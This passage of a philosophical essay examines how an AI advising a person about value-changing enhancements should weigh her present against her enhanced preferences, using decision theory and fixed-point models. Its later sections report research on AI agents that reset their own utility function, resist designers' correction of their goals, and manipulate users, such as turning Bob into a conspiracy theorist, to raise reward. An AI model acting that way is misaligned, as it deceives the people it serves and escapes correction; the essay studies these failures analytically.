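But a change in an advertising tagline was enough to overcome this reluctance. When the tagline described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, participants became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. The Paxil slogan makes the same appeal. If a few words can have this effect, Helen shouldn't rely heavily on a feeling that X would or wouldn't be true to herself.

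People's moral views also affect what they count as someone's true self. In three studies published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Participants with different values therefore disagreed about which behaviour showed who someone really was. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or from their feelings.

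Kevin Tobia found a related effect in 2015 with a story based on Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after the accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The change was equally large in both versions, but participants were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person when he had become cruel.

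People seem to judge themselves in a similar way. *Authenticity is more than self-enhancement* cites research in which people considered their own positive behaviour more authentic than their negative behaviour. So if Helen took X and came to care less about her brother, he would probably say the real Helen had gone. Helen would approve of her new priorities and might say she had finally become herself. An AI that relied on either opinion to decide whether her new preferences were authentic would partly be judging them by whether that person liked them.

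### When both selves pass

Suppose Helen takes X knowing fully how it will change her. Afterwards, she accepts how she came to have her new preferences and can still revise them for good reasons. The new preferences behind her 90 would then pass every test except endorsement in advance. Her present preferences would pass too. She didn't choose the genes, parents and schools that shaped them, but she endorses them on reflection and can change her mind. The tests therefore rule out neither the 30 nor the 90, and she still needs a rule for deciding between them.

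A stricter filter doesn't help much. Requiring endorsement in advance would remove the 90, but only by giving present Helen a veto, which in this case amounts to the rule of serving present values. Excluding every preference with a cause outside the person would remove the 30 as well, along with nearly everything else anyone wants.

We could also ask which Helen is more authentic. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think people can express their true selves to different degrees, and that a radical change sometimes helps them do so more fully. But they also think that which features belong to a person's true self depends, in an important sense, on which features that person values. Jonathan Pugh, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, who discuss this view in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, have doubts about the last claim. If that claim is right, it can't help Helen decide about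 X, because she and her enhanced self value different things.

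## When each enhanced self wants another change

If Helen tries to avoid choosing between her two rankings by taking only small steps that she approves of at the time, she could still end up with X, the outcome she now ranks last. She approves of M today and would approve of X after M, so taking stock after M, as Blackford advises, wouldn't prevent this.

### Why approval doesn't carry over

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C, as "taller than" does. Endorsement isn't transitive when each step changes the person who has to endorse the next one. Helen now approves of becoming the person who would choose X, but she doesn't approve of X.

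Each version of Helen, taken alone, has consistent preferences, unlike the self-torturer, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes electric current through his body. Once a week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up one more. Yet he would rather be at 0 than in excruciating pain at 1,000, even with a fortune. His preferences are circular, although they never change. He might escape by thinking more clearly about where he is heading, but M would make Helen think more clearly and she would still want X.

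In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid used a chain of this kind against John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

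Locke's defenders can repair his theory by counting the whole chain of overlapping memories, which makes the general the same person as the boy. It would be a mistake to repair endorsement the same way. Helen's approval matters because it shows that she accepts an outcome. A chain of approvals shows only that each self accepted the next step, and Helen doesn't accept X.

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines following such a chain himself. He starts by wanting to be more altruistic, and each new version of him cares about a wider range of things. Armstrong 7 values all objects and would destroy life, because living things destroy other things. Armstrong sees no reason to accept these values just because they developed from his own. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values, so the fact that a process would lead him to certain values doesn't justify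 them. When later values conflict greatly with his initial ones, he wants the initial ones to take priority.

Yudkowsky, whose proposal of coherent extrapolated volition was being criticized, replied that an AI would ask which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. Other readers disagreed about which step it was, and their suggestions included both the first and the last. An AI would need such a rule to extrapolate anyone safely. But Helen can object to where the steps lead without finding a faulty one.

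### The Gandhi pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about a longer chain of changes. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he might accept $1 million to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist, and he could donate the money and perhaps save lives.

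Suppose he gets the same offer every time he accepts, and each pill removes one percentage point of his original reluctance to murder. Suppose also that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous than he already is. The original Gandhi would like to take five pills and stop with $5 million. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance and is comfortable with going down to 90%. The Gandhi at 90% is comfortable with 85%, and so on, until he has $100 million and no objection to murder.

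Refusing the first pill would prevent this, but Gandhi would be giving up $5 million for his charity to avoid a change he hardly minds. Alexander suggests that he commit to a limit before he starts, such as by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

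Alexander uses an example from his own life to explain why a fence can hold. He is playing a computer game and has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same is true at 12:10, and he could go on like this until sunrise. But if he set midnight as his limit early in the evening, he must either stop then or abandon the only limit he was likely to respect and probably play all night. That prospect frightens him into turning off the computer. The limit works partly because midnight stands out from the times around it, which makes it a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling). A limit of 12:10 would have been easier to move to 12:20.

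The friend who holds Gandhi's possessions works in another way, by adding a penalty for taking the sixth pill. Helen would need this kind of fence. Gandhi at 95% still doesn't want to become a murderer, so the thought of where the pills lead might stop him. Helen after M would be looking forward to X, so she would stop only if going on meant losing something she valued at more than five points, the margin by which she would then prefer X to M. She would have to arrange the penalty today, because after M she wouldn't want to.

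### Planning around a later self

Economists have studied the same problem since 1956, when Robert Strotz described a consumer who makes the best plan for her future spending and then abandons it, even though she had predicted her future wants correctly. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains the options with Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict. This person would most like to take a drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

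Helen's ratings have the same structure, with M as harmless use, X as addiction and R as never starting, but the structure alone doesn't show whose preference is better. The drug gives the addict a craving, while M would give Helen a better memory and sharper reasoning, so she has more reason than the addict to take her later preference seriously.

Some changes in Helen's ratings would cause no trouble. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, count tastes as changed only if the later self ranks the remaining possibilities differently. If M raised her rating of M from 70 to 75 and left X at 30, she would happily keep to her plan. She abandons it because her ranking of M and X reverses.

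A *naive* chooser ignores the coming change. She takes M because it has the highest rating today, expects to stop there, and then goes on to X.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and rejects any plan she won't carry out. She sees that taking M means ending up at X, so she compares X at 30 with R at 60 and stays as she is.

The philosopher Edward McClennen added a third type in 1990, the *resolute* chooser. She adopts the plan that looks best at the start, which here is to take M and stop, and keeps to it even when she later prefers something else.

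| Chooser | Where Helen ends up | Her rating of it today | Her rating of it once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | X | 30 | 90 |
| Sophisticated | R | 60 | 60 |
| Resolute | M | 70 | 75 |

The naive chooser does worst by today's ratings but best by the ratings in the last column. She was wrong about what she would do, whichever ratings we use. Whether that mistake left her worse off depends on whether her present or her enhanced values count, so the theory of planning can't settle it.

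To be sophisticated, Helen needs an accurate forecast, which her AI can supply, and a willingness to give up M. She stays at R because she can't trust herself to stop at M, even though she prefers M to R today, by 70 to 60, and would still prefer it after M, by 75 to 50. Foresight doesn't always change the outcome. If she rated R at only 20 today, a sophisticated Helen would also take M and go on to X, since she would prefer X to staying as she is.

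Being resolute would get her M, but only if her later self cooperates. Let *q* be the probability that Helen stops after M. By her present ratings, taking M is then worth

70*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 40*q*.

This is more than the 60 for R only if *q* is above 75%, so a half-hearted resolution would be worse than staying as she is.

### Why resolve is hardest when values have changed

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, shows one obstacle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't. You will then have no reason to drink, and because you know this tonight, it is hard to form the intention.

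Helen has a similar difficulty. Her resolution to stop is useful today because it makes M safe to take. After M she will already have the benefit, so stopping will gain her nothing. If she foresees this, she may be unable to make the resolution sincerely.

People do keep resolutions. Someone saving for retirement may be tempted to spend this month's contribution on a small luxury. But she wanted a decent retirement before the temptation and will want one after it, so she can resist by thinking about an aim she still has. Similarly, the game player who stops at midnight can expect to be glad in the morning.

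After M, Helen couldn't expect to be glad later that she had stopped. She would rate X above M for as long as she kept her new values, and if she went on to X, she would favour it even more strongly, by 90 to 30. Unlike the retirement saver, who has to overcome a passing impulse, Helen would have to act against her considered judgement. She would also think the plan was made by someone who understood less than she did.

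She might still keep to the plan out of respect for her earlier self, who took M only because she trusted her later self to stop. If keeping faith with that earlier self were worth more than five points to her, she would stay at M. That is a small amount, but if she rated X at 95 after M instead of 80, keeping faith would have to be worth more than 20 points. The plan also depends on M not changing her sense of loyalty, so a motivational enhancement would be riskier than a purely cognitive one.

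Laboratory experiments have given mixed results on how people choose. Hey and Panaccione, in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, asked people to divide up a sum of money and classified most of them as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and few as naive. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007) reports that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and that very few were sophisticated. Because the two studies differ on how common naivety is, it is hard to say which type Helen is likely to be. Neither experiment gave people new values halfway through, so the resolute subjects didn't face the hardest part of her problem.

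### Which enhanced self should decide?

Anyone who thinks Helen should defer to her enhanced values has to decide which enhanced self to consult. With the three original options, the choice makes no difference, because she would rank X first both after M and after X. But suppose the clinic adds another enhancement, Y. After M, Helen would rate Y at 10, so she would still recommend X. After X, she would rate Y at 95, above the 90 she gives X, so she would recommend Y. After Y, she might want yet another change, and nobody has shown that such a chain must end.

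One reason to defer to the first enhanced self is that present Helen could understand her and check much of what she said. But who comes first depends on how the clinic divides the procedure. If it sold M in ten instalments, the first enhanced self would be a woman with a slightly better memory who agreed with present Helen about nearly everything, whereas if it offered only X, she would be Helen after X. It would be strange if the authority to decide about Helen's life depended on how a clinic packaged its services.

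The case for deferring to the last self is that she would know and understand the most. Anyone who trusts Helen after M because she is more capable than Helen today has the same reason to trust Helen after X more, and Helen after Y more still. The same reasoning applies to every later change, so if the changes never end, there is no last self to defer to.

One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a compromise in which an AI could move only two or three steps away from a person's present values. The person's extrapolated self could then approve a higher or lower limit. Counting steps brings back the packaging problem. The regress also starts again if an enhanced self can raise the limit, because she may want further change more than the person who set it did.

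Another reader suggested simulating an argument between the first self and the last, and accepting the last self's values only if she could convince the first. This test wouldn't depend on the number of steps. But a far more capable mind might win by manipulation, and the AI would need a way to tell that from honest persuasion. The first self might also remain unconvinced out of ignorance. Lukas Gloor, replying to Armstrong, imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposed rights for black people because women might be next. Gloor thought this first self should have no vote on the conclusion until he had gone through all the arguments for it.

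Gloor's reply works when each step is an argument that starts from what the first self already values. It applies to whatever part of Helen's change comes from understanding more, but not to new motives that a procedure simply gives her, because there is no argument for those motives that she hasn't yet heard.

Alexander's Gandhi has a better reason for choosing his stage. He stops at 95% because that may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. Helen could similarly agree to defer to any enhanced self who still cared about her brother, however many steps it took to get there. Her choice of stage would then not depend on how the clinic packages the changes, but it would still depend on her present values. An enhanced self who had stopped caring about her brother would choose a different stage, just as the Gandhi at 95% would rather stop at 90%.

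## Whether repeated self-endorsed enhancement settles on stable values

If Helen's changes eventually stopped, she would at least have a final self to consult. Whether they stop depends on what each set of values would lead someone to choose next, and so does whether people who start with different values end up with the same values.

### A model with one number

Let a number, *v*, stand for a person's values. At 0 she cares only about the people close to her, and at 100 she cares only about discovery. Let *f*(*v*) be the number she would choose to have next. If she is at 80 and would like to be at 50, then *f*(80) = 50. Once she is at 50, she chooses again by her new values. If *f*(*v*) = *v*, she wants no change, and *v* is a fixed point.

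Real values have many more dimensions, and people's choices depend on what is on offer. But even one number can produce very different results.

| Rule for the next choice | Start | Next four values | Where the chain goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*v*) = 0.5*v* + 10 | 80 | 50, 35, 27.5, 23.75 | Towards 20 |
| *f*(*v*) = 0.5*v* + 10 | 0 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Towards 20 |
| *f*(*v*) = 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), staying between 0 and 100 | 55 | 56, 57.2, 58.64, 60.37 | To 100 |
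| *f*(*v*) = 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), staying between 0 and 100 | 45 | 44, 42.8, 41.36, 39.63 | To 0 |
| *f*(*v*) = 100 − *v* | 30 | 70, 30, 70, 30 | Back and forth for ever |
| *f*(*v*) = *v* + 1, with no upper limit | 50 | 51, 52, 53, 54 | Upwards for ever |

Under 0.5*v* + 10, everyone wants to move halfway to 20. Someone who starts at 80 is 60 points away, then 30 after one step and 15 after two. She never reaches 20, but after ten steps she is within 0.06 of it.

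Under the rule 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), people want more of whatever they already favour. Someone at 55 cares slightly more about discovery than about people, and wants to care about it even more. She reaches 100 in 13 steps, and someone who starts at 45 reaches 0 in the same number. A person at exactly 50 stays there, but a person at 50.1 ends up at 100. An end point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, so here the basin of 100 is everything above 50.

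Under 100 − *v*, the person always wants to be like her opposite. When *v* is 30, she admires people who live for their work, and when it is 70, she misses her family. Under *v* + 1, she always wants to be a little more curious than she is.

### What would guarantee a single end point

Mathematicians have known since the 1920s of a condition that guarantees one end point for everybody. There must be some number *c*, less than 1, such that for any two starting points *x* and *y*,

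|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *c*|*x* − *y*|.

A rule that meets this condition is called a contraction. Under such a rule, two people with different values would always choose next values that are closer together, by at least a fixed proportion. After *n* steps, the gap between them is at most *c*ⁿ times its original size, so it shrinks towards zero. Only the rule 0.5*v* + 10 is a contraction, with *c* = 0.5. Under 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), the gap between people at 45 and 55 grows from 10 points to 12 in one step. Under the other two rules, gaps stay the same size.

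The fixed proportion matters. Suppose that Helen starts at 1, that *v* has no upper limit, and that *f*(*v*) = *v* + 1/*v*. Her next values are 2, 2.5, 2.9 and about 3.24. Each change is smaller than the one before, and the gap between her and anyone who starts above 1 shrinks at every step. But the gap shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion, and her values never settle. They pass 100 after about 5,000 steps and keep rising. So Helen couldn't conclude that she was close to her final values just because each enhancement changed her less than the last.

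The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved a better-known theorem with much weaker assumptions and a much weaker conclusion: any continuous rule that takes the range from 0 to 100 into itself has at least one fixed point. (Continuous means that a tiny difference in present values never causes a jump in the values chosen next.) With one number, this is easy to see. Someone at 0 can only stay or go up, and someone at 100 can only stay or go down. If neither stays, the choice must switch from going up to going down somewhere between them, and a person at that point would stay where she is.

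Brouwer's theorem doesn't show that repeated enhancement leads anyone to a fixed point. The rule 100 − *v* has a fixed point at 50, but a person who starts at 30 alternates between 70 and 30 forever. Under the rule 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), anyone who starts near but not at 50 moves further from it with each enhancement. If the rule is discontinuous, there may be no fixed point. For example, if everyone below 50 chooses 60 and everyone else chooses 40, nobody chooses to keep the value they have.

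Choices between procedures probably jump from one option to another, since a clinic sells M or X and nothing in between. One can't tell from Helen's chain, which runs from M to X and stops, whether a real enhancement would bring people's values together. Researchers would need to know what many people would choose at each stage.

### When improvements cannot go in circles

A clinic could sell the same two procedures forever to someone who alternated between 30 and 70. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives conditions that rule out such a cycle.

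He studies people whose preferences change with what they consume. He calls these preferences adaptive if a person who prefers a new option before she has it would still prefer it after getting used to it. For example, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after settling there. The person who alternates between 30 and 70 fails this test because she stops preferring 70 once she has it.

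An improvement sequence is a series of changes in which a person prefers each new option to the one she has, by the preferences she holds at the time. Von Weizsäcker's theorem is that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence ever returns to its starting point. The proof relies on several assumptions about preferences for goods:

- Small changes in the goods, or in the person's tastes, don't reverse a clear preference.
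- More of every good is always better.
- If someone's tastes change, the lines connecting combinations of goods she values equally before and after the change either coincide or cross only once.
- With more than two goods, someone who can improve her position by going from *x* to *z* through *y* can also do it through some mixture of *x* and *z*.

He also proves the converse, assuming further that what a person with a fixed budget eventually buys doesn't depend on her initial tastes. His later article *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) combines the two results into the claim that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

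The theorem's assumptions fit goods like bread and wine, which people can buy in any quantity, much better than a choice among three procedures. Von Weizsäcker gives a three-option example where the theorem fails. A person who has A ranks B first, then A, then C. Once she has B, she ranks C first, then B, then A. Once she has C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. After each move she prefers her new option to the one she left, so her preferences are adaptive, but she goes from A to B to C and back to A.

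Helen can't go in a circle, though, because her ratings meet a simpler condition that von Weizsäcker also describes. Each option gets its highest rating from the self who lives with it. Her ratings as she goes from R to M to X are therefore

60 < 70 ≤ 75 < 80 ≤ 90.

The rises from 60 to 70 and from 75 to 80 come from moves she prefers at the time, and the other two come from living with what she chose. Since her rating of her own life rises with every move, she can never return to a life she has left. The proof doesn't require that her different selves really share a common scale. Whether she returns to an earlier life depends only on how each self ranks the options, so any numbers that fit those rankings and meet the condition are enough.

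If a person chooses from a clinic's fixed list of enhancements and never returns to values she had before, she must eventually stop. But if the clinic keeps adding procedures, she could go on forever without repeating herself, for example by always choosing to become a little more curious.

When there are no circles, von Weizsäcker can give every option a score that doesn't depend on anyone's current tastes. One option scores higher than another exactly when a sequence of improvements leads from the second to the first. For Helen, X would score highest and R lowest. This looks like an argument for X, since she can get from R to X by steps she approves of, but not from X to R.

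Von Weizsäcker, though, relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom to treat the score as a measure of what is better. Under this axiom, people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their preferences will change on the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and it probably is for someone slowly acquiring a taste for better wine. But Helen today gives X a 30 and R a 60, so if she expected to spend most of her life at X, she would rather stay as she is. The axiom therefore assumes an answer to the question on which her present and enhanced selves disagree.

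His work also covers people who could settle on more than one choice. A consumer might be content with either basket A or basket B, both within her budget, even though B has the higher score. Small changes from A don't help her, and the series of improvements leading to B passes through baskets she can't afford. She could borrow and repay later, but she is unlikely to know that. Von Weizsäcker suspects that countries get stuck in the same way. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and he guesses that two of the three would be better off with another country's.

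He calls the boundary between the two basins a watershed. An advertiser can profit by pushing a customer across it, and he suggests that cigarette advertising may do this. Under the rule 50 + 1.2(*v* − 50), a clinic that used a clever brochure to move a customer from 49 to 51 would change her final values from 0 to 100, and she would approve of every later step.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

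Steve Omohundro's argument, discussed in the case for present values, implies that an agent would refuse to change its goals at all. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved when this is true in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts in the world and selects the utility function it will use at the next step. Which utility function it selects depends on how it evaluates the future.

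A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so its best move is to adopt one that gives every situation the maximum score. In the paper's example, a programmer builds an agent to win at chess, but a bug lets the agent send a command that resets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The agent sends the command and then has no reason to play well.

An *ignorant* agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but expects to keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

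A *realistic* agent judges outcomes by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out optimal, its later choices will always be as good, by its original utility function, as those its original version would have made. It may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster. The chess agent would leave its goal alone, because a version that scored every position at 1 would win fewer games.

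Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They still assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on whether it has modified itself, and that it can combine any action with any utility function, including its current one.

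Helen doesn't have that last freedom, because she can't get the memory that comes with M without the change in values. So the theorem doesn't show that a person with perfect foresight would refuse every enhancement.

In the model, every utility function is a fixed point for a realistic agent, so *f*(*v*) = *v* for all *v*. Each agent's goals are perfectly stable, but two agents with different goals never get closer together. Hedonistic agents can all adopt the same utility function in a single step, wherever they start, but the goal they end up with isn't worth having.

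Everitt and colleagues also note that goal stability can be a fault. A realistic agent given the wrong goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and one meant to learn better goals over time might switch off the learning. Helen has a similar reason not to make her present values permanent, since she may discover that some of them were mistakes.

### Reasons to expect convergence

A person's own values can settle without matching anyone else's, as with the realistic agents. Someone who hopes that enhancement will make people's values converge needs a reason to think that people who start with different values will end up with the same ones.

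People often want different things because they believe different things, and better minds with the same evidence should agree on more facts. This is the most plausible reason to expect their values to converge. Two sisters who disagree about whether to move their father into a nursing home may have different ideas of what life there is like. But if one cares more about his safety and the other about his freedom, even perfect knowledge of the home might not settle their disagreement.

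Clearer thinking could also remove inconsistencies. A man who hates cruelty to animals but eats factory-farmed chicken might notice the conflict once his reasoning improved. He could resolve it by giving up chicken, or by deciding that he doesn't care about chickens after all. Either change would make him consistent, so two people who started with the same inconsistency could end up further apart than they began.

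Moral realism offers a more ambitious reason to expect values to settle. If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, people with better minds might discover those truths. But enhancement would have to improve people's grasp of moral truth in particular. Someone could also recognize what was right and not care. If enhancement made Helen see that she ought to give away most of her money, she might still keep it.

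In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether future people will deliberately bring about a nearly ideal future. They compare such a future to an island that an expedition is trying to find, and had argued in an earlier essay that the island is small and far away. One way to reach it would be for most people to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to promote what is good. In their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they write that decision-makers would have to avoid every major moral mistake, want to promote good outcomes and be able to do so.

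They think a more likely path is for only some people to converge, or for people to be only partly motivated by what is good, and for groups with different moral views to trade and compromise. This is a much more modest hope than universal agreement. A group that ended up at 100 in the model could still make deals with a group at 0, for example by agreeing to leave each other's projects alone. But such compromise doesn't show that the groups' values will converge.

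Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition doesn't assume that people's values will converge. An AI would act on what people would want only where the extrapolation converges and their wishes agree. This requirement limits the damage from divergence but doesn't make divergence less likely. If extrapolation led some people to opposite values, the AI would have no mandate to favour either side, though it could still prevent a famine that all of them would hate.

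### Reasons to expect divergence

Initial differences in values can grow if people tend to choose more of what they already value. A woman who slightly prefers solitude might choose an enhancement that lets her enjoy it more, and then have even less reason to want one that would make her more sociable. Her brother, who slightly prefers company, might do the reverse, and their preferences could diverge without either of them reasoning badly.

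The order of the steps can matter even for people who start with the same values. Suppose one procedure halves *v* and another adds 20. Someone who starts at 60 goes to 30 and then 50 if she halves first, but to 80 and then 40 if she adds first. If she would be content to stop at either result, the order makes a permanent difference of 10 points. In real cases, an early step might also lead someone to refuse a later one. A man who became much more compassionate, for example, might refuse a procedure for emotional detachment that he would have accepted a month before.

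Being able to choose motives directly could make both problems worse. Nearly everyone gets hungry, feels pain and wants other people's approval, and these shared needs keep human values from drifting very far apart. A person who could edit those needs would lose that restraint. One person might remove her need for approval because she thought it made her conformist, while another might strengthen his because he thought it made him kind.

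More recent work on AI doesn't rely on a single ideal either. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They describe an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape with several good attractors, states towards which the AI tends to move, and connect these with flourishing in different contexts. They don't want AI systems to impose any one idea of the good life, because what makes a life good may vary with culture, individual development and circumstances.

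Their landscape describes how AI systems behave, so it doesn't forecast where enhanced people's values would go. But if good lives already vary this much among people with similar bodies and brains, it is hard to see why they would vary less once people could redesign both. On the other hand, Laukkonen and colleagues also mention surveys in several countries that found some universal patterns in flourishing, such as the importance of social connections. This is a reason to expect some agreement among people who keep their social needs, but a weaker one for people who can turn them off.

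Enhanced people seem likely to agree about more facts and to have fewer confused desires, but there isn't much reason to expect them all to arrive at the same basic preferences. The best argument that they would depends on moral realism, and even then people would have to care about the moral truth once they found it.

### Stability is not merit

Even if Helen's values settled, that wouldn't make them good. A dogmatist who regards doubt as a sin would never choose to become more open-minded, so his values would be stable whether or not they were good. The clinic's procedure for making Helen rate her unchanged life at 95 could also make her values stable, if it left her rating every alternative lower.

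A fixed point doesn't have to be pleasant, because it depends only on which option the enhanced person ranks first. If Helen after X rated X, M and R at 5, 2 and 1 instead of 90, 30 and 20, she would be miserable and would still choose to stay. X is the only fixed point in her table, but that gives her no reason today to stop ranking it last.

Values can also be good without being stable. A student who hopes that studying history will change what she cares about hasn't reached a fixed point, but nobody would advise her to put off studying until she has. Instability becomes a problem when it stops people from carrying out their plans, as it would for someone who kept alternating between 30 and 70 and abandoned every project halfway through.

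If people with very different values all ended up with the same ones, how impressive that was would depend on why they agreed. A defender of convergence could cite such agreement as something different from stability, but the rule for changing values can produce it by itself. Under 0.5*v* + 10, everyone approaches 20, and if we change the 10 to 40, everyone approaches 80. The agreement is equally complete in both cases. If a hundred people took the same enhancement and ended up with the same values, Helen would learn mostly about the enhancement. She would have better evidence if people reached similar values by quite different methods, such as long study, conversation and several unrelated procedures, and could still criticize those values.

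## What an AI would do under each rule

Whoever influences a person's choice of enhancement also influences what she will want afterwards. Helen's AI could have this influence, since it advises her, can book the clinic, and decides what to tell her about life after enhancement. It can therefore affect which Helen will later judge its work, so developers who want it to please her have to specify which Helen they mean.

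### A reward function that can change

Developers commonly train an AI to maximize a reward function, which scores each event. The usual methods assume that one fixed function describes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead use a reward function with a parameter, *θ*, which represents everything about a person that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each column of Helen's table corresponds to a different value of *θ*.

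At step *t*, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, the person is in condition *θ*ₜ and the AI takes an action *a*ₜ. The action can change both the world and the person. Suppose a course of events lasts *n* steps. The AI could score it in any of these ways, with each sum running from *t* = 0 to *t* = *n* − 1:

- Initial reward: Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*₀)
- Real-time reward: Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*ₜ)
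- Final reward: Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*ₙ)

The formulas differ only in *θ*. With initial reward, the person as she was at the start judges everything, as under the rule of serving present values. With final reward, the person she has become judges everything, including what happened before she changed. With real-time reward, the person she is at each step judges that step.

The AI can alter every value of *θ* except *θ*₀, which describes the person before the AI started work. Under real-time and final reward, it can therefore raise its score by changing the person.

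### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing. If it stops showing them to him, he goes back to his old self. Bob would score each step like this:

| | Bob's old self | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

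Under real-time reward, the AI gets −100 for the first step on which it shows Bob conspiracy theories and 100 for each such step after that. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Under final reward, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion a score of 100.

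Under the initial reward rule, the AI protects Bob if he is his old self when it starts work. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep him that way and convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

They also give an example with the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After she exercises, she wants it to nudge her, even on days when she will be tired again. Many people who would condemn an AI for converting Bob would be happy for one to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers gives the same answer in both cases.

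### An alteration that makes Helen content with anything

Suppose the clinic adds an alteration, Z, that would make Helen content with anything. After Z she would rate every outcome at 100, including Z itself. Today she rates Z at 0, and suppose she would still do so after M or X. Z is a more extreme version of the procedure that would make her rate her unchanged life at 95.

An AI that maximizes Helen's later satisfaction compares 60 for R, 75 for M, 90 for X and 100 for Z, so it picks Z. No preferences are easier to satisfy than the ones she would have after Z, because she would be as pleased with neglect as with help. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that an AI built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

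Giving her present ratings some weight doesn't necessarily stop the AI from picking Z. With a weight of *w* on those ratings, Z scores 100 − 100*w*. At *w* = 0.2, Z gets 80, X gets 78 and M gets 74. The AI would pick Z at any weight below 0.25, X between 0.25 and 3/11 (about 0.27), and M at any weight above that. So Z, the alteration she likes least, now wins at almost every weight where X used to win.

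Real-time reward gives the same result. If Helen's present self judges one year and her new self judges the next four, the averages are again 80, 78 and 74. With only two years after the change, M would still win. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average score after the change exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin, an AI that uses real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change.

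This might suggest building AIs that plan only a short way ahead, since they would have less time to change people and less to gain from it. However, a short horizon can also hide the drawbacks of influencing people. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a high score at once but leaves users disillusioned, and only an AI that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. A longer horizon would reveal no such drawback to Z, since Helen would never complain.

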